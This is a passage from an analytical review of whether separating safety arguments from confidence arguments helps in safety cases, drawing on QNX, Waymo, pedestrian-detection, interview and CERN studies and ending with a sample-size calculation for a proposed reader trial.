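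This turned up more than 20 problems that earlier cases had missed. Some were trivial, but others needed slow changes to procedures, and QNX sent the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, 13 "concession requests", each reporting a departure from ISO 26262 with a plan to correct it. Hobbs describes three of the problems. The last column shows where the 2011 entry rule would put each doubt.

| What the engineers doubted | What they found | Place in a two-layer argument |
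|---|---|---|
| Programmers always publish the results of an automatic code check with each change | Some did not publish them again after reviewers asked for revisions | Confidence argument |
| Customers hear about safety-related bugs on time | The regular reports were sometimes late | Safety argument, or an operational argument linked to it |
| Deliberately injected faults resemble real random errors | The tests did not truly represent real errors | Confidence argument, at the link from the test results |

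Hobbs says that an ordinary audit could have found all three, and he attributes the difference to the question asked. Programmers said yes when asked whether they followed the process, but when asked whether they could think of an occasion when someone had not, some mentioned a worry they had held for some time and had thought too small to report.

The result is impressive for a product that auditors had repeatedly certified. But it is a before-and-after comparison by an employee, and Hobbs does not say how many problems the earlier cases had found. Nor is it evidence against a two-layer argument, because QNX had not tried one. The 2011 method also asks authors to list assurance deficits, which they could do by asking QNX's question. The experience suggests that asking for doubts matters more than which diagram they go in.

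Hobbs reports a significant reduction in work but doesn't give the hours saved. The saving came from no longer preparing the Bayesian network, so it doesn't show how much work a confidence argument would take.

### How Waymo judges its own safety case

ISO 26262 is not enough for automated cars because they can cause harm even when no component has failed, for example when the software misreads a scene. Some research on automated driving explicitly separates the safety and confidence arguments. *Risk Management Core* (2023), a framework for representing risk, has a primary argument that the remaining risk is below the unreasonable level, and a confidence argument that records concerns about uncertainty and justifies the response to them. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) makes a more basic distinction between collecting evidence from safety processes and arguing that this evidence establishes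 safety.

Waymo, which runs a commercial driverless ride-hailing service, does it differently. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, explain that the company writes its safety case as tables in ordinary language, without diagrams. For each of its testing methods, Waymo states an acceptance criterion, meaning the result that counts as good enough. Two claims support it:

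- The criterion is reasonable.
- The method provides credible evidence that the system meets the criterion.

One method tests how well the system avoids collisions when another road user starts the conflict. To pass, the system must do at least as well as a reference driver model called NIEON across groups of scenarios. The argument that NIEON is a fair standard belongs to the first claim, and the argument that the tests are sound and cover enough situations to the second. Hawkins and colleagues would move much of this to a confidence argument, but Waymo keeps it in the main one. To reduce confirmation bias, Favarò and colleagues also added two columns to the tables, one for limitations and one for counter-arguments, where authors note which alternatives they rejected and why.

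They also introduced the "case credibility assessment". It includes a top-down review of whether the criteria are reasonable and together support the overall claim, and a bottom-up review of the rigour and coverage of the evidence. It also checks whether the company keeps the case up to date and follows its own policies.

Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing a Safety Case*, develop the bottom-up part into a scoring method. An assessor makes three judgements:

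- Procedural support, for each claim: has the company specified a process that supports the claim?
- Implementation support, for each claim: can the company show that people applied the process?
- Evidence status, for each item of evidence, independently of the claims it supports.

Suppose a claim depends on engineers investigating every hard-braking event before the next software release. A clear written procedure would score well on procedural support. If the records show that engineers skipped some events, implementation support should score low. A single score would not distinguish a missing procedure from one that engineers don't always follow.

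This is a review of the safety argument, not a second argument. The assessor produces scores and findings, mainly for internal decisions about what to improve, whereas a confidence argument gives reasons that an outside reader can dispute. The scores might help an author find assurance deficits, but someone would still have to explain why the remaining ones are acceptable. Both kinds of support concern processes, so a claim could score well on both and still rest on a poor inference. Schnelle and colleagues call the method "not conclusive on its own", and the top-down part of the 2023 scheme is the natural place to examine inferences.

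Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited how Waymo manages and assesses its safety case. The auditors reviewed policy documents and interviewed staff. According to Waymo, they confirmed that the programme follows an industry guide on assessing safety cases and meets ISO 15026-2, a standard for assurance cases. The audit, as Waymo reports it, independently supports the process but does not establish that the claims are true. Favarò and colleagues published the method but not the safety case itself, so outsiders cannot see which claims scored badly or what limitations Waymo recorded.

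### A confidence argument for pedestrian recognition

Machine learning makes it much harder to establish confidence in evidence. Engineers cannot fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, so they train a neural network on example images and test it on others. Assessors have no agreed set of tests for deciding whether the results are good enough. *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (2019), by Simon Burton and Lydia Gauerhof of Bosch, Richard Hawkins and others, uses claim points to address this problem.

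Their safety argument claims that the network meets its performance requirements in a defined environment. Six claim points mark the places that need further justification:

1. The assumptions about the environment and the rest of the car are valid.
2. The performance required of the network is enough for the safety of the whole system.
3. The training process and choice of network are suitable.
4. The training data are sufficient.
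5. The test data are sufficient.
6. The results from the test data are sufficient to support the performance claim.

Burton and colleagues leave the first two to the safety case for the whole car and concentrate on the last two. They write the step from test results to real performance as a condition:

(A holds for every image in S) and (E(S) > target) ⇒ P(G | A) > required performance

S is the set of test images, and A stands for the assumptions, such as that street furniture may hide part of a person. E(S) is the measured result, such as the proportion of tests passed. G is the guarantee, such as that the network detects the person. The condition means that a good enough score on the test images implies a high enough probability of correct behaviour on every image that fits the assumptions. A safety case that cites a test score relies on this implication, and the confidence argument has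 to justify it.

They tried this on a research model, not the software of a car on sale. The network was trained on CityPersons, a public set of street images, and was required to detect partly hidden pedestrians. They looked for feature maps, internal layers of the network that respond to particular patterns, that reacted to the lower half of the body. They then masked the lower half of every detected pedestrian in a test set of 383 images and compared the responses of ten of these maps.

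The maps were active in 80% to 85% of cases when the whole person was visible, but in only 5% to 25% when the lower half was masked. One map fell from 84.63% to 5%. Burton and colleagues took this as a sign that the network might focus too much on legs, which an overall test score would not reveal.

The figures support a narrower conclusion. Burton and colleagues chose these maps because they responded to the lower body, so it was predictable that the maps would respond less when it was covered. The researchers do not report how many masked pedestrians the network missed. In the one masked image they print, the network still finds the woman, though it also mistakes a road sign for a person. The experiment shows what parts of the network respond to and gives a reason to test partly hidden pedestrians separately.

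They then asked four questions about two kinds of evidence: ordinary testing on a set of images, and a published method for checking whether small changes to an image can fool the network.

| Question | Testing on a set of images | Checking robustness to small changes |
|---|---|---|
| Can it reveal the relevant faults? | It measures overall performance but can miss systematic faults, such as undue focus on legs | It finds faults due to small changes, within limits that the analyst sets |
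| Does the measurement relate to the required performance? | Failures on realistic images show real weaknesses, but conditions on the road may differ | The relationship is unclear |
| Is the sample representative? | It probably shares the biases of the training data and may lack rare, dangerous situations | The search is exhaustive around each chosen image, so a lot depends on the choice |
| Can engineers extrapolate the result? | Only as far as the size and spread of the image set allow | No clear method exists |

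Burton and colleagues concluded that existing ways of evaluating such networks provide evidence of "only limited value" for a safety case. They used the confidence argument to state openly that the evidence was not good enough, whereas every deficit examined in the 2011 insulin pump example turned out to be tolerable. However, they had no product to defend, and a manufacturer seeking approval would find it much harder to make the same admission.

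Burton's later work quantifies some of this doubt. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, distinguish primary evidence, such as a measured score, from secondary evidence about how far to trust it. They combine the two with subjective logic, a form of probability that represents uncertainty explicitly. In their experiments, common performance measures given as a single figure tended to overestimate a model's performance. An engineer who enters a bare score in the safety argument may therefore overstate both the network's performance and the strength of the evidence for it.

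## What do practitioners and reviewers say about clarity, effort and disclosed weaknesses?

Two groups of researchers have interviewed practitioners from several industries about safety cases, one in 2018 and one in 2024. Very few of the interviewees are known to have used a separate confidence argument, so most of the benefits and drawbacks they reported concern safety cases or confidence assessment in general. Confidence assessment covers any technique for judging how far to believe a safety case, from peer review to numerical models.

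### Clarity

The most direct claim that separation makes arguments clearer comes from Hawkins and colleagues, who proposed it. At the end of their 2011 paper, they report in one sentence that, in their "preliminary experience", separate confidence arguments had, as they expected, made the arguments clearer and so easier to understand, and the core safety argument smaller. They don't say how many arguments they wrote, for which systems, how much smaller the core argument became, or who found the result clearer.

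Taking material out of the core argument almost automatically makes it smaller, though the whole safety case may well have grown. Better understanding is the more important benefit, but checking it would require testing readers who had not written the argument, and Hawkins and colleagues don't mention doing so.

Other practitioners do complain about size. For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues invited 45 people and interviewed the nine who agreed: two software developers, two safety analysts, a research engineer, two assessors from a US federal certifying agency and two university researchers. After the interviews, participants rated the importance of each benefit and challenge from 1 to 5. The highest-rated challenge was finding their way around a large safety case and understanding it, especially as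 a diagram. Problems of uncertainty, trust and confidence came fifth out of seven challenges.

Six of the nine advised authors to keep the argument direct and clearly divided. One of the federal assessors wanted the structure of the claims to be "very logically divided". Hawkins and colleagues wanted the same qualities in a safety argument, but Cheng and colleagues do not report anyone suggesting a separate confidence argument to achieve them. Separating the arguments should help if large cases are hard to read because supporting details obscure the main argument, but it would add to the problem if they simply contain too many boxes. The ratings don't distinguish between these explanations.

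The interviews also give some reason to be cautious about adding notation. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated the communication value of safety cases 3.86 on average, but the ease of engaging with the diagrams only 3.14. Five of them recommended combining diagrams with text and tables, and one safety analyst used GSN only in small amounts, with prose to explain each diagram. In the 2024 interviews, 17 of 19 participants had used a structured notation such as GSN. Four expressed negative views of such notations, and one of these was concerned that syntax details distract from the argument.

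Claim points are one more symbol for readers to learn. In the doctoral thesis *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Diemert (2026) warns that readers can easily mistake the "point" in "assurance claim point" for a score, as if a claim were worth five points.

### How many practitioners have used a separate confidence argument?

The best available answer comes from *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024), which appeared in a journal in September 2025. The three University of Victoria researchers interviewed 19 people who had worked on safety cases or other assurance cases for real systems, and asked how they judged whether to believe a case. Sixteen had reviewed cases and 14 had written them, so at least 11 had done both. Two analysts then labelled each passage of the transcripts by topic.

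All 19 participants had used some form of peer review. Twelve had used defeaters, and nine had used checklists, often drawn from a published standard. Five had gone through an argument one step at a time, asking whether the claims below justified the claim above. Only three had used separate confidence arguments. The thesis retells the interviews at length, including what participants thought of review, defeaters and numerical methods, but it does not describe what these three thought of their confidence arguments.

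The three may be an undercount. The researchers asked open questions and avoided asking "have you used method X?", because naming methods might have led people towards an answer. But participants tend to answer open questions with whatever is on their mind. Peer review, a familiar activity with a familiar name, probably comes to mind more easily than claim points, which are a detail of how somebody drew a diagram. Diemert describes claim points as lying on the boundary between developing a case and evaluating it, so a participant who had used them while writing a case might not have thought of them when asked about assessing one.

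The sample is another reason not to read three out of 19 as a rate. It was a convenience sample of the researchers' professional contacts and contacts of those contacts. A random sample wasn't realistic, because nobody has a list of everyone who works on safety cases. But Diemert works for Critical Systems Labs, a company that sells software for managing safety cases, and he has published on arguing safety with defeaters. His contacts probably include more people who use defeaters than a random sample would. Researchers recruiting from York's contacts might have found more claim points.

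Diemert and colleagues checked whether they had done enough interviews. Participants had raised 90% of the topics that came up by the eleventh interview and the rest by the eighteenth, which suggests that further interviews of the same kind would have added few new topics. The check doesn't make the count for any one method more representative.

Even so, the gap between 12 and three is large. Diemert notes in the thesis that practitioners took up defeaters faster than claim points, although researchers have known about claim points for at least as long. He suggests that defeaters are highly rewarding because they counter the tendency to look only for support, and authors can add them to a case without reorganising it. He also suggests that they let authors express doubts that a formal safety process might otherwise have no place for. A separate confidence argument also provides such a place,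 but the author has to build a second structure first. Claim points probably also lagged because they entered the official GSN notation only in 2021, about three years before the interviews.

### Effort

All 19 participants named at least one barrier to assessing confidence, and the table lists the eight most common. The last column is an inference from how the 2011 method works, because Diemert and colleagues did not ask specifically about separate confidence arguments.

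| Barrier | Participants | Does it apply to a separate confidence argument? |
|---|---|---|
| More work | 13 | Yes: the author writes a further piece of argument for each link covered |
| Inadequate guidance | 12 | Partly: templates exist, but deciding which links to cover and which deficits to accept is left to judgement |
| Results are hard to interpret | 10 | Less so: participants were mainly worried about numerical scores, and a confidence argument gives reasons |
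| Subjectivity | 9 | Yes: experts decide whether a deficit is tolerable |
| "Confidence in confidence" | 9 | Yes: the reader has to decide whether to believe the confidence argument |
| Immature methods | 8 | Unclear: this was a complaint about numerical methods |
| Safety culture | 7 | Yes: the argument may record problems that managers do not want to hear about |
| Few organisations write assurance cases | 6 | Yes: there has to be a safety argument to attach it to |

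One participant, talking about review, said that asking people to look at every step of a GSN safety case can become "quite labour intensive". An author who applies the 2011 method completely must give every step the same attention and also write a justification for each.

Participants complained about guidance because they found descriptions of the methods hard to follow, didn't know which method suited which situation, and felt that standards required them to write a case without including instructions on how to judge it. One also pointed out that engineering courses don't usually teach the subject.

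"Confidence in confidence" is the problem of trusting the assessment itself. A numerical method may give a precise answer that nobody can check, and a search for defeaters has no obvious stopping point. The 2011 method has a stopping rule for confidence arguments, but the rule depends on what a reasonable observer would accept, and two reviewers could disagree about that.

Despite these barriers, 17 of the 19 said that confidence assessment had a positive effect on their projects. One called the effect neutral. Three described negative effects on particular projects but also described projects where it had helped. This result favours confidence assessment as a whole, but it provides very little evidence about separating the arguments, because at least 14 of the 17 did not report using a separate confidence argument and everyone had used review.

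Eight participants thought confidence assessment should be mandatory, and another eight thought standards should recommend it. Many of those who did not call for it to be mandatory said that requiring it would be unreasonable because there are no minimum criteria and no widely recognised method apart from review.

None of this evidence quantifies the extra work. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) estimated how many hours numerical methods take by counting the decisions a user has to make. For an argument of about 350 elements, the estimates were 13 hours for their own method, Certus, 14 for a method using a Bayesian network, and 26 for one using Dempster-Shafer theory, which extends probability to represent ignorance separately from disbelief. These figures assume that software supplies sensible defaults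 for most steps.

Diemert and Weber estimated by intuition that each judgement about an item of evidence takes five minutes and each decision about how belief passes up the argument takes 30 seconds. Their model argument has 132 items of evidence, so judging the evidence takes 11 of the 13 hours for Certus. If each judgement took ten minutes, the total would be about 24 hours. They call the estimates rough illustrations and say that somebody would need to time real users.

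Their model does not cover separate confidence arguments, but their data allow a rough estimate of how large one would be. They based the model's size on the average of six published arguments, which was about 370 elements, including 110 items of evidence. The 2011 template has nine claims for every item of evidence, six detailed ones about trustworthiness and appropriateness and three more general ones above them. Covering all the evidence in an average case would therefore add 990 claims, not counting any for the inferences and context. The published arguments already contain many defeaters, which serve some of the same purpose, and Hawkins and colleagues advise authors to be selective. But the calculation suggests why practitioners who already worry about labour might not attempt a complete confidence argument.

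### Do authors disclose more weaknesses?

One participant in the 2024 interviews said of their organisation's first attempt to doubt its own case, "We discovered something like 25 problems that we had not seen previously." Similarly, engineers at BlackBerry QNX found more than 20 new problems when they wrote down reasons for doubt. The interviews are anonymous, so readers can't tell whether the two accounts are independent. In both, people found the problems by asking what might be wrong, not by separating the safety and confidence arguments.

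Authors also admit weaknesses within a single published argument. All six arguments that Diemert and Weber used contain defeaters, from 45 in one to 153 in another, so the 127 that reviewers found in the Open PCA pump's safety case look fairly ordinary. For five of the six, Diemert and Weber also report how many doubts the authors could not resolve. Those authors raised 548 defeaters in total and left 100 doubts open, from seven in one argument to 37 in a demonstration safety case for a ventilator.

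These five cases are probably more candid than most. Diemert or his employer was involved in all of them, and the cases use a method designed to bring out doubts. A company that preferred to leave out its doubts would also be less likely to publish its case. Still, the five cases show that authors can record unresolved doubts openly without a separate confidence argument.

### Why authors might leave weaknesses out

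An author who finds a weakness in a safety case has several reasons not to write it down, and most of them apply regardless of how many arguments the case has.

Interview participants disagreed about whether to leave a defeater in the case after answering it. Some thought that a record of problems found and solved made the case more convincing. Others thought it invited undue criticism from readers who did not know the technique. Unanswered doubts are worse, because a manager may ask how the company can release a system that its own engineers doubt. Diemert replies in the thesis that real systems always involve doubt, whether or not anyone records it, and that a list of remaining doubts gives decision makers something definite to discuss.

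Acting on a doubt also takes time and money. Diemert recalls at least one case from his industrial work in which doubts he and his colleagues found while preparing the argument delayed the deployment of high-risk infrastructure. The delay was a good outcome if the doubts were serious, but a project manager with a deadline may see it differently. The seven participants who named safety culture as a barrier were describing this sort of pressure. One said that people see the safety case, or even the safety culture, as a hindrance.

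Commercial and other sensitivities mainly limit what outsiders see. Diemert notes that researchers generally struggle to study complete cases. Cheng and colleagues' participants said that the sensitivity of their fields limits how freely they can share real examples, which makes it harder for newcomers to learn to write a good case. A confidence argument may be even more sensitive than the safety argument, because it describes how the company works and where its evidence is weak.

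There may be legal reasons too. If the maker has written that a gap in its evidence is acceptable, a claimant could use that document after an accident to help show that the maker knew about the gap. The maker might use the same document to help show that it had considered the gap carefully and had reasons for its decision.

For *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025), researchers held a workshop at a large carmaker on how staff might use security cases. The carmaker's security experts ranked a use for a "legal risk owner" among the highest, so the researchers interviewed a senior legal counsel. This is evidence that a legal department might want to use the case, but not that it would ask engineers to leave weaknesses out.

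Companies may also worry about how a regulator will react to an explicit degree of doubt. One participant in the 2024 interviews imagined telling a regulator that the company was 86% confident that the system would not harm anyone, and thought this would be hard to defend. An argument in words avoids such a number, which makes disclosure easier but also makes it easier to be vague.

Separating the two arguments could strengthen or weaken these incentives. Reviewers would expect to find weaknesses in the confidence argument, so they may ask why if it lists none. But a company could easily withhold that argument, which contains the most sensitive material, and send customers only the safety argument. None of the interviews or case studies examined whether companies do this.

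### What reviewers need from a disclosed weakness

Some of Cheng and colleagues' participants thought safety cases were too flexible, because a manufacturer writes its own justification and may overlook or omit something important. They mentioned confirmation bias and conflicts of interest. A confidence argument does not remove this problem, since the same manufacturer writes it and chooses which deficits to list. One of the federal assessors found safety cases useful once a problem had come up, because the structure let both sides be more specific about it. Claim points might help with that, since each one marks a particular link in the argument, but the assessor was talking about ordinary safety cases.

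Reviewers also need to know how the author dealt with each doubt. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, reviewed 46 papers, most of them on defeaters and some on documentation in neighbouring fields, and concluded that authors record defeaters inconsistently and with too little explanation. They drew up 16 criteria for a good record. Among other things, it should state:

- how someone discovered the doubt, and what expertise that person had
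- why the author accepted or dismissed it
- which part of the system it affects, and under what conditions
- what risk remains after the response, and what would cause the author to look at it again

They also want authors to keep the discussion of rejected doubts, because a reviewer who sees only the final version cannot tell what the author considered and dropped. They warn that without such records, a company could game an audit by making its case look more thoroughly challenged than it was, for example by listing many trivial doubts and answering them all.

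They propose a standard form, the Defeater Card, which they tried on two case studies of their own. They reviewed literature and drew on their own experience but did not survey reviewers, and they leave user studies to future work. The form would fit either kind of safety case. In a two-layer argument, an author could attach it at the claim point where the doubt arises. There it would record who raised a deficit and which other doubts the author dismissed, which the 2011 template does not cover.

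## How strong is the evidence that separation helps?

The evidence that separating the two arguments helps is weak, mainly because nobody seems to have compared separate arguments with a single argument containing the same material. There are sensible reasons to expect a benefit, and some experience with real and realistic systems is consistent with them. But that experience could have other explanations, such as people benefiting from looking for doubts at all, whether or not the arguments are separate.

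"Separation helps" also covers several claims that need different evidence. Graydon (2020), in *Towards Efficacy Hypotheses for Safety Cases*, suggested a form for testable claims: a certain kind of argument produces more or better value of some kind, for some person, than an alternative does. For the two-layer argument, this gives at least four claims:

- Reviewers find more weaknesses than they would in a single argument.
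- Readers understand the core safety argument better.
- Authors disclose more weaknesses.
- Developers get more assurance for the effort they spend.

Some of these could be true and others false. For example, authors might disclose more weaknesses, but reviewers might miss more of the undisclosed ones because they now have two diagrams to read.

### What each kind of evidence can show

| Kind of evidence | Example | What it can show | Support for separation |
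|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | The 2011 insulin pump | An author can apply the method | Very weak |
| Official recommendation | FDA's advice on confidence cases | Experienced people find the idea sensible | Weak, unless they have tried it |
| Practitioner's account | BlackBerry QNX's certification | Something useful happened on a real product | Weak, because QNX used one argument |
| Reconstruction of a standard | Explicate '78 | Existing requirements fit into two layers | Moderate for fit, very weak for benefit |
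| Review of an existing case | The Open PCA pump | Which doubts a reviewer finds, and what authors change in response | Moderate for writing about confidence, weak for separating it |
| Interviews | The 19 practitioners interviewed in 2024 | What people use and what they think of it | Very weak, because only three had used a separate argument |
| Regulator's figures | FDA's pilot | Whether results changed over time | Very weak, because FDA did not isolate confidence cases |
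| Controlled comparison | No published example | Whether separation caused a difference | None yet |

Invented examples are by far the most common. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) say in *Safety Cases* that an example used only for illustration has "explanatory value, but no external validity", meaning that it can't show how the method would perform elsewhere. Hawkins's own work would also have to meet this fairly strict standard. Invented examples may also be too easy. Millet, Diemert and colleagues observe in *Assurance Case Arguments in the Large* that most public arguments rely on generic claims such as "All hazards have been identified" and differ a lot from finished industrial ones.

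In most of these studies, the people who judged the method had helped invent it. At least one of the four people behind the 2011 proposal worked on the York software comparison, the DO-178C reconstruction, the pedestrian recognition study and the operational arguments. The Open PCA review is an exception, but its authors were promoting a notation of their own. The findings may still be right, but people who expected the split to work set the criteria for success.

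Hawkins and colleagues also had no agreed measure of clarity, and asking people whether something is clear can give conflicting answers. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), participants strongly agreed that the procedure for fault tree analysis was clear and well structured, but moderately disagreed that they were never confused when using it. When Hawkins and colleagues wrote that separate confidence arguments had made arguments clearer, they could have meant that the arguments were better structured, that they confused people less, or simply that the main diagram had fewer boxes.

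The evidence on effort has a similar gap, because nobody has published how many hours a separate confidence argument adds. Companies could supply this figure, but they keep most of their safety cases confidential, so outsiders can't check reported benefits or repeat the analysis with a different method.

### How the advice spread without new data

In 2021 the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group recommended that an assurance case include three separate but connected arguments. The risk and confidence arguments follow the 2011 proposal. The group added a conformance argument, which may refer to the other two but may not itself claim that the risk is low enough.

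The addition addresses a confusion between compliance and safety that was common among car makers. A conformance argument can also expose disagreements about what a standard means. The group's example breaks one objective of DO-178B into claims, including one that certain arithmetic errors will not occur while the program runs. This lets a reviewer see how the developer interpreted the objective.

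The group reports no new data to support the split. It says it developed the chapter from the ideas of Hawkins and colleagues, and it repeats their list of difficulties. The main change is that it now attributes the difficulties to mixing three kinds of argument. The chapter again uses a hypothetical insulin pump, simplified for illustration. The example now has seven top-level claim points instead of five, and some of the deficits are new. In one, an inexperienced engineer wrote the design document, and independent review is supposed to make this tolerable.

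In the same guidance, the group was more cautious about challenging an argument from the opposing side, admitting that the practice is immature and "lacking in public domain examples of real world use". The same seems to be true of two-layer arguments, but the chapter on them has no such warning.

FDA's guidance, the SCSC group's guidance and Hawkins (2025) all cite the 2011 paper, Hawkins as his source for saying that unified arguments are still the most common form. These repeated endorsements add little evidence, because they all rest on one proposal, which the paper supported with a sentence about preliminary experience. FDA's endorsement adds the most, because its reviewers had read real submissions, but it covers only the hazard analysis.

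The group reached its advice by consensus among authors, reviewers and assessors from universities and industry, so the advice probably reflects a good deal of unpublished experience. But readers cannot tell how many of those people had used a separate confidence argument, or whether any had tried one and given it up.

### What better tests look like

NASA commissioned two reports on assurance cases in general, both by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill. *Current Practices in Constructing and Evaluating Assurance Cases With Applications to Aviation* (2015) collects twelve examples from a range of fields and reviews methods for evaluating assurance cases. *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (2017) deals with their effectiveness. According to Habli and colleagues, its results come entirely from published literature, very little of which was systematic empirical work, and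 from interviews in which people described their own practice.

Habli and colleagues list seven claims about assurance cases that the 2017 report extracted, including that assurance cases organise information more effectively than conventional methods and that they offer an efficient route to certification. None of the seven is about separating safety from confidence. Even the basic question of whether safety cases are worth their cost is still open.

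A more demanding test is to try to make a method fail. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, did this for 12 techniques that calculate a level of confidence in an argument. They first tried to reproduce each technique's published example, and succeeded for ten. They then altered those examples so that a sensible person could tell roughly what the answer should be. Nine of the ten techniques gave an implausible answer for at least one altered example.

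One of the nine came from the University of Pennsylvania group that worked on the generic painkiller pump. Graydon and Holloway applied it to a system with 21 hazards. They then supposed that the evidence for one hazard had turned out to be strongly negative. Finally, they merged 19 of the other hazards into one, without changing the system or what was known about it. The technique calculated these values for the claim that all hazards are under control:

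| Version of the argument | Support | Counter-support | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good evidence for every hazard | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| Strongly negative evidence for one hazard | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
| The same negative evidence, with 19 other hazards merged into one | 0.079 | 0.053 | 0.868 |

With one technique, bad news about a single hazard barely affects the result, but an arbitrary change in how the analyst lists the other hazards changes it drastically. Another technique failed on the issue that FDA's confidence case addresses. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the completeness of the hazard analysis from 99.9% to 0.1%, the technique's calculated confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

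These results count only against the calculations, but one counterexample also applies to confidence arguments written in words. It concerns a technique that judges a hazard log by four questions, including whether the checker was independent of the author, whether there are attendance records for the hazard workshops, and whether there is information on the competence of the staff. Graydon and Holloway imagine two engineers whom everybody knows to be incompetent. They work independently, attend the workshops and have well-documented histories of bad work. All four answers are positive, so the log looks very trustworthy. An author who filled a confidence argument with claims about process could make the same mistake.

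Only two of the 12 proposals included an empirical assessment. One was an experiment with 31 master's students, whose judgements the researchers used both to set the technique's parameters and to test it. The other was a survey of 21 safety experts who had watched a presentation, 13 of whom agreed that the approach would lead to more accurate assessments. Graydon and Holloway doubted that the experts could know this, and pointed out that respondents sometimes give the answers they think researchers want.

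Nobody seems to have run a similar test on written confidence arguments, though it would be inexpensive. Someone could take a system with a known fatal flaw, fill in the 2011 template as a conscientious author would have before the accident, and see whether the flaw shows up. Given the Nimrod's 30 years of successful flying, the template might not reveal that aircraft's flaw. Graydon and Holloway also recommend checking repeatability, which for a confidence argument would mean asking two teams to examine the same safety argument and comparing the deficits they list.

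### What the CERN study measured

A study of CERN's Large Hadron Collider, first published in 2023, is a more careful report on a single case. *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, by Viger, Joyce and colleagues, gives the full results. The collider's beams carry enough energy to wreck the machine, so a protection system detects trouble and diverts them into a large graphite block. Four people, three of them from the company Critical Systems Labs, wrote an assurance case for that system from public documents. CERN's experts then reviewed the assurance case.

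The case had 506 elements and took 91.9 workdays, including the time needed to learn about the system. At eight hours a day, that is roughly an hour and a half per element. The total is more useful than most such figures because the engineers recorded their days, while FDA only estimated its figure for pump safety cases. Viger and colleagues call the cost negligible compared with the roughly $200 million cost of the protection system. A manager would more likely want to compare it with the cost of another method of finding the same problems, but Viger and colleagues did not try one.

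The argument contained 105 defeaters. After the review by CERN's experts, ten of them were relevant doubts that the public documents had not dealt with in detail. This does not show that CERN's engineers had been unaware of them. Viger and colleagues also calculated two scores:

- Precision was 1, because the experts accepted all 102 doubts that the team had classed as relevant.
- Recall was 0.94, because the experts identified six more relevant doubts that the team had missed or wrongly classified, and 102 out of 108 is 94%.

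The second score is generous because the experts reviewed an argument that other people had structured, and the calculation leaves out any doubt that neither group thought of. Viger and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one mature, well-documented system, and they expect lower scores elsewhere.

The study put the doubts directly into a single argument, so it does not test separation. It is still a good model for such a test, because the team recorded the hours, counted the doubts, had outsiders check them and published the whole case. If another team wrote a two-layer case from the same documents, readers could compare the two cases.

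### Do readers do better with one format than another?

Experiments with readers on related notations give some reason to be wary of people's preferences. *STL* (2023) tested how well people could check formal specifications of a system's behaviour presented as raw formulas, text or trees. Participants tended to prefer text, but their performance did not differ significantly between the three formats. They were most divided about the trees, which some found easiest and others hardest. GSN diagrams are also tree-like, so experienced engineers' liking for a new layout is not good evidence that they will find more errors with it.

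Comprehension is fairly easy to score. In *Assessing the Understandability and Acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees for Modelling Security Requirements* (2024), 25 participants answered about 77% of the test questions correctly, although most had received no training in the notation. They understood fragments of the diagrams better than they could apply them in practice. A similar test for safety arguments would therefore need a realistic review task as well as questions about what the symbols mean.

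### Process before notation

Hawkins himself now puts less weight on diagrams. In his 2025 paper he argues that existing notations are good enough and that the largest improvements will come from a better process for writing safety cases. His method has six stages:

1. Develop one level of the risk argument.
2. Look for significant challenges to it.
3. Decide how to deal with each challenge.
4. Carry out those decisions, then return to the first stage for the next level.
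5. Have people who did not write the safety case review it.
6. Monitor the system in use and update the safety case.

In the third stage, the author can respond to the challenge in five ways: rebut it, change the system or the risk argument, write a confidence argument, write an operational argument, or arrange to monitor for the problem. A confidence argument is suitable when the doubt is about uncertainty, such as whether a document is up to date. In 2011, authors started from the links in the diagram and asked what would justify each one.

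Writing confidence arguments only in response to challenges should reduce the work considerably. Hawkins raises five challenges to the top level of his 2025 pump example, and only two of them lead to confidence arguments, whereas the 2021 guidance had seven claim points there. He still keeps the safety and confidence arguments separate, as proposed in 2011, but a confidence argument now depends on somebody first thinking of a good objection.

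BlackBerry QNX's experience supports this emphasis, but the method itself has no such support yet. Hawkins illustrates the method with a simple invented example and leaves trials on more complex systems and by independent developers to future work. The method also depends heavily on a safety case author's willingness to challenge their own argument. An author who can't think of a challenge will produce a short, tidy safety case even if the argument is weak.

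### An illustrative trial

The following trial is an illustration, and nobody has run it. It tests whether reviewers find more weaknesses when the two arguments are separate.

Researchers take a realistic safety case and prepare two versions with identical wording. One puts the confidence claims in a separate argument linked by claim points, and the other adds them as extra branches of a single argument. Both contain a planted deficit. For example, the test report for the pump's blockage alarm might concern an earlier release of the software, which a careful reader could discover by comparing version numbers. The researchers assign readers to a version at random, train both groups for the same length of time and ask them to list reasons for rejecting the case. The markers do not know which version each reader had.

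Suppose that half of the readers find the deficit in the single argument, and that the researchers would consider an increase to 65% worthwhile. The number of readers needed in each group is:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.50 and p₂ is 0.65. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that does not exist to 5% and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The sum in square brackets is 0.25 + 0.2275 = 0.4775, so n = 7.84 × 0.4775 / 0.0225 ≈ 166.4. The trial needs 167 readers per group, or 334 in total.

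A trial with 20 readers per group could reliably detect only an increase from 50% to roughly 88% or more, so finding no difference would be weak evidence that separation doesn't help.

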